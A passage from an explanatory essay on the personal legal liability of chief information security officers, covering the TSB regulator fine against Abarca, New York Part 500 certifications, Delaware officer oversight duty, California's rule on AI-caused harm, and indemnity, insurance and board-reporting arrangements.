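Abarca was TSB's chief information officer, responsible for technology in general. Over a weekend in April 2018, the bank moved its systems to a new platform built by SABIS, a technology supplier with the same parent company. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed almost immediately, and problems affected all 550 branches.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) faults Abarca for how he supervised the supplier, SABIS. On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers. Several of those assurances were hedged or about the future, and Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. In a paper recommending that the bank go ahead, he said that SABIS was ready and that its letter could be relied on, but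 he did not attach the letter. He had also failed to have the bank formally reassess SABIS after smaller launches ran into problems.

The regulator found that he had broken the rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business compliant. It fined him £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he settled. Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* describes this as the first action against a senior manager for breaching these conduct rules, and puts TSB's own fines at £48.5 million.

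This case is the closest of the three to a withheld override, because Abarca knew that the launch could be stopped. He had been instrumental in postponing it the previous September. But the regulator fined him for accepting the supplier's word and passing it on, not for failing to stop the launch a second time. A CISO would make a similar mistake if she relied on a vendor's letter to tell her board that a face check works equally well for everyone.

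### Three rules that could reach an override

New York's Part 500 requires the CISO and the firm's highest-ranking executive to sign a filing by 15 April each year on the firm's compliance during the previous calendar year. If they certify that the firm materially complied, they need data and documents sufficient to show it. Otherwise they must acknowledge that it did not, identify the sections it violated, describe the extent of the violations, and either give a timetable for fixing them or confirm that they have been fixed. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years. Part 500 sets no separate fine for the signatories, but someone who knowingly signs a false filing could be liable under general laws against false statements to public bodies.

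Delaware law matters because many large American companies are incorporated there. In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in a McDonald's shareholder suit that officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. The shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Under the ruling, officers must make a good-faith effort to set up ways of learning about problems in their own areas, and must deal with serious warning signs or report them to their superiors. They may also have to report especially glaring problems outside those areas.

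Breach is hard to prove because carelessness is not enough. Shareholders have to show that the officer acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring her duty. The court dismissed the McDonald's suit that March without deciding whether Fairhurst had breached the duty.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Infosecurity Magazine, citing a law firm's analysis, tells security leaders that "AI made the decision" is no longer a defence on its own. That is a fair summary, but the statute removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing. A defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

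### One override made and one withheld

A hypothetical New York bank is incorporated in Delaware and has customers in California. On 3 June a phone network fails, and 4,000 customers cannot receive their sign-in codes. The CISO suspends the second factor for all of them for two days. Thieves who already have the passwords of 12 customers steal $600,000.

The bank has probably broken Part 500, because she approved no equivalent control in writing. Whether two days make the bank materially non-compliant for the year is open to argument. She will be safer in April if she can produce a record of the decision and of how the bank assessed its compliance than if she signs the certification without one. Delaware's duty of oversight is a smaller worry, because a hurried mistake made to help customers isn't bad faith. Her position would look worse if the fraud desk had reported the first thefts that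 evening and she had ignored the message. California's rule hardly matters, because a person removed the control and the bank has no autonomous AI to blame.

Now suppose that in the autumn three monthly reports show her that the bank's face check rejects one group of customers four times as often as the rest. She could offer that group another strong way to prove their identity, but she does nothing. One customer in the group cannot access his savings, loses the house he was buying and sues the bank.

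Part 500 probably gives her no trouble this time, because its requirements mostly concern keeping the wrong people out. Her position under Delaware law is worse than it was in June, because the reports were warning signs in her own area and she read three of them. A shareholder would still have to prove bad faith and harm to the company. His claim would be stronger if the face check broke discrimination law than if it only lost the bank some business, because Delaware's courts have been reluctant to treat poor handling of an ordinary business risk as a failure of oversight.

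In California the bank cannot defend itself by arguing that the face check acted on its own. It can still dispute whether the rejection caused the customer to lose his house. The statute does not settle whether an executive personally "used" software that her employer bought, and the customer has little reason to sue her when the bank has the money. American law generally holds officers liable for wrongs they take part in, but not because of their job title alone.

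So two of the three rules are stricter about the override she withheld. A lawyer advising this CISO would probably worry more about the three reports, even though the earlier cases and experiments suggested that people tend to blame the leader who lets a thief in.

### What security leaders fear

In *The CISO Report 2026*, published by Splunk, which sells security software, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine reports both figures but not the number of respondents or the wording of the question. With at least 300 respondents each year, chance alone would be very unlikely to explain the 22-point rise, but a different mix of respondents or a reworded question might.

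Security leaders' concern about personal liability is also a poor measure of their legal risk. Sullivan lied about a breach he had helped hide, and Brown's case ended without a finding. Infosecurity Magazine expects a major lawsuit over whether executives are liable for what AI agents do autonomously, but reports that no court has yet decided one. Fear of liability may do more harm than the law if it leads CISOs to keep a larger number of legitimate users locked out.

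### Whether authority should match accountability

The traditional complaint is that companies blame CISOs for things CISOs cannot control. Experts interviewed for TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) want CISOs' authority to match their accountability, since otherwise they may take the blame for AI incidents they couldn't have prevented.

Security leaders should be held liable only for outcomes they had the power to change. The best reason is fairness, because nobody deserves blame for something she could not control. The practical reason is that punishing one person makes the next more careful only if the next person can act differently. A CISO who answers for breaches but cannot change the help desk's procedures will use whatever powers she does have, and the easiest one to use is blocking more people. New York's regulator seems to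 have recognized this problem when it proposed that a CISO should have "adequate authority", although it later dropped the phrase.

SC World instead proposes holding the people who already make the risky decisions accountable for them. These people know things about their decisions that a CISO does not, and a CISO who had to approve them all would become a bottleneck and own every failure. One objection is that sharing out decisions leaves nobody responsible, but the article argues that this better describes the present arrangement.

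In *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield*, Erwin (2026) makes a related case as the CISO of Fastly, a company that sells internet delivery and security services. In Fastly's own survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO was ultimately accountable for a breach, although other teams did much of the work of handling one. Only 43% said ownership was clear, and another 43% said it was not. Of the organisations surveyed, 94% reported changing their policies because of CISO liability.

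Erwin accepts that some of these changes are useful, but he objects that legal support and careful disclosure don't repair systems, so a company can protect its CISO well and remain just as easy to break into. He wants boards to ask whether the CISO had the means to fix a known problem and, if the company put off the repair, who accepted the risk. The article gives no sample size for the survey, which found that 62% of organisations think shared responsibility speeds up their response to incidents. The survey recorded opinions and did not time the responses.

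Both camps want the person who makes a decision to answer for it. SC World proposes holding other executives accountable for their own decisions, whereas the traditional remedy gives those decisions to the CISO. Which is better depends on the decision. An analyst can lift a block in minutes and a CISO can suspend a faulty sign-in rule within hours, so they should have the power to do so and answer for how they use it. The executive whose budget and customers are affected should decide whether to pay for a better face check.

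SC World's scheme requires a named person for each decision because, SC World argues, committees can't be held to deadlines. But it assigns the most serious decision, accepting risk on behalf of the whole organisation, to a risk committee. A company that adopted the scheme could make the committee's chair responsible for getting a decision by a fixed date.

The three cases give neither camp much support. More authority would not have helped Sullivan, who had plenty and misused it. Abarca was formally responsible for the supplier and could have demanded better evidence. Brown may have lacked the power to fix everything his colleagues complained about, but the claims that survived concerned what he and SolarWinds said about the company's security, and a CISO can refuse to sign a statement she knows is false even without a budget.

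### Indemnity and insurance

An indemnity is a company's promise to pay an employee's legal costs and sometimes what she has to pay out. It is most useful in cases like Brown's, where a defendant spends two years fighting allegations that end in no finding. Delaware requires companies to repay the defence costs of certain officers who win. Since 2021 this requirement has covered posts such as chief executive, chief financial officer and chief legal officer, along with officers named in certain securities filings and those who agree in writing to be sued in the state's courts. A CISO is often none of these, so she should ask for a written agreement before she takes the job.

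Delaware lets a company indemnify only people who acted in good faith, however generous the agreement, which would make it hard to cover someone who did what Sullivan did. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the company can generally pay the officer's expenses but not the damages she owes it. In Britain, financial regulators generally bar a firm from paying a manager's fine or insuring against it, so Abarca presumably had to pay the £81,620 himself.

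Directors' and officers' insurance can fill some of these gaps, including damages that a Delaware company is not allowed to pay. But policies differ in whom they cover, and a CISO who is not formally an officer may be left out. Most policies exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it. Infosecurity Magazine warns that some also exclude "known risks", which may leave claims about AI uncovered. A careful CISO's written warnings could then count against her by helping the insurer show that the company knew of the risk.

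### Written risk acceptance and access to the board

Suppose the CISO asks for $400,000 to replace the face check, and the head of retail banking refuses. A signed risk acceptance would record the error rates, the people affected, the cheaper measures they considered, the executive's reasons and a review date. SC World argues that this document protects the CISO after an incident because it shows someone else accepted the risk. It also makes the executive think harder about refusing, which probably benefits customers more.

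The document does not protect her if she then tells the public or a regulator something different. The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement* reports that SolarWinds engineers, and sometimes Brown, had raised the company's security risks internally. The judge held that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown knew of facts contradicting the security statement on the company's website. Written warnings help a CISO whose public statements match them, but may hurt her otherwise. An executive also can't sign away customers' rights. If the face check unlawfully discriminates, a risk acceptance merely shows who decided to keep using it.

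A right to go to the board covers disagreements between the CISO and the other executive, and cases where the chief executive is the problem. Under SC World's scheme, a risk committee takes over any of the CISO's policy exceptions that last beyond a set period or threaten the company's compliance. The two-day suspension in June would have gone to the committee because it threatened compliance. The largest risks go on to a committee of the board.

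Such a right would also help a CISO meet her duty to the company under Delaware law, which includes reporting warning signs upwards. She should not have to report only through the chief executive. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive but not its general counsel, and telling the chief executive did not help his defence. A better arrangement would let the CISO speak to the board's audit committee without other executives present, and would record her warning and the directors' answer in the minutes. This would be of little use if the chief executive could then dismiss her, so her contract might require the audit committee to approve her dismissal.
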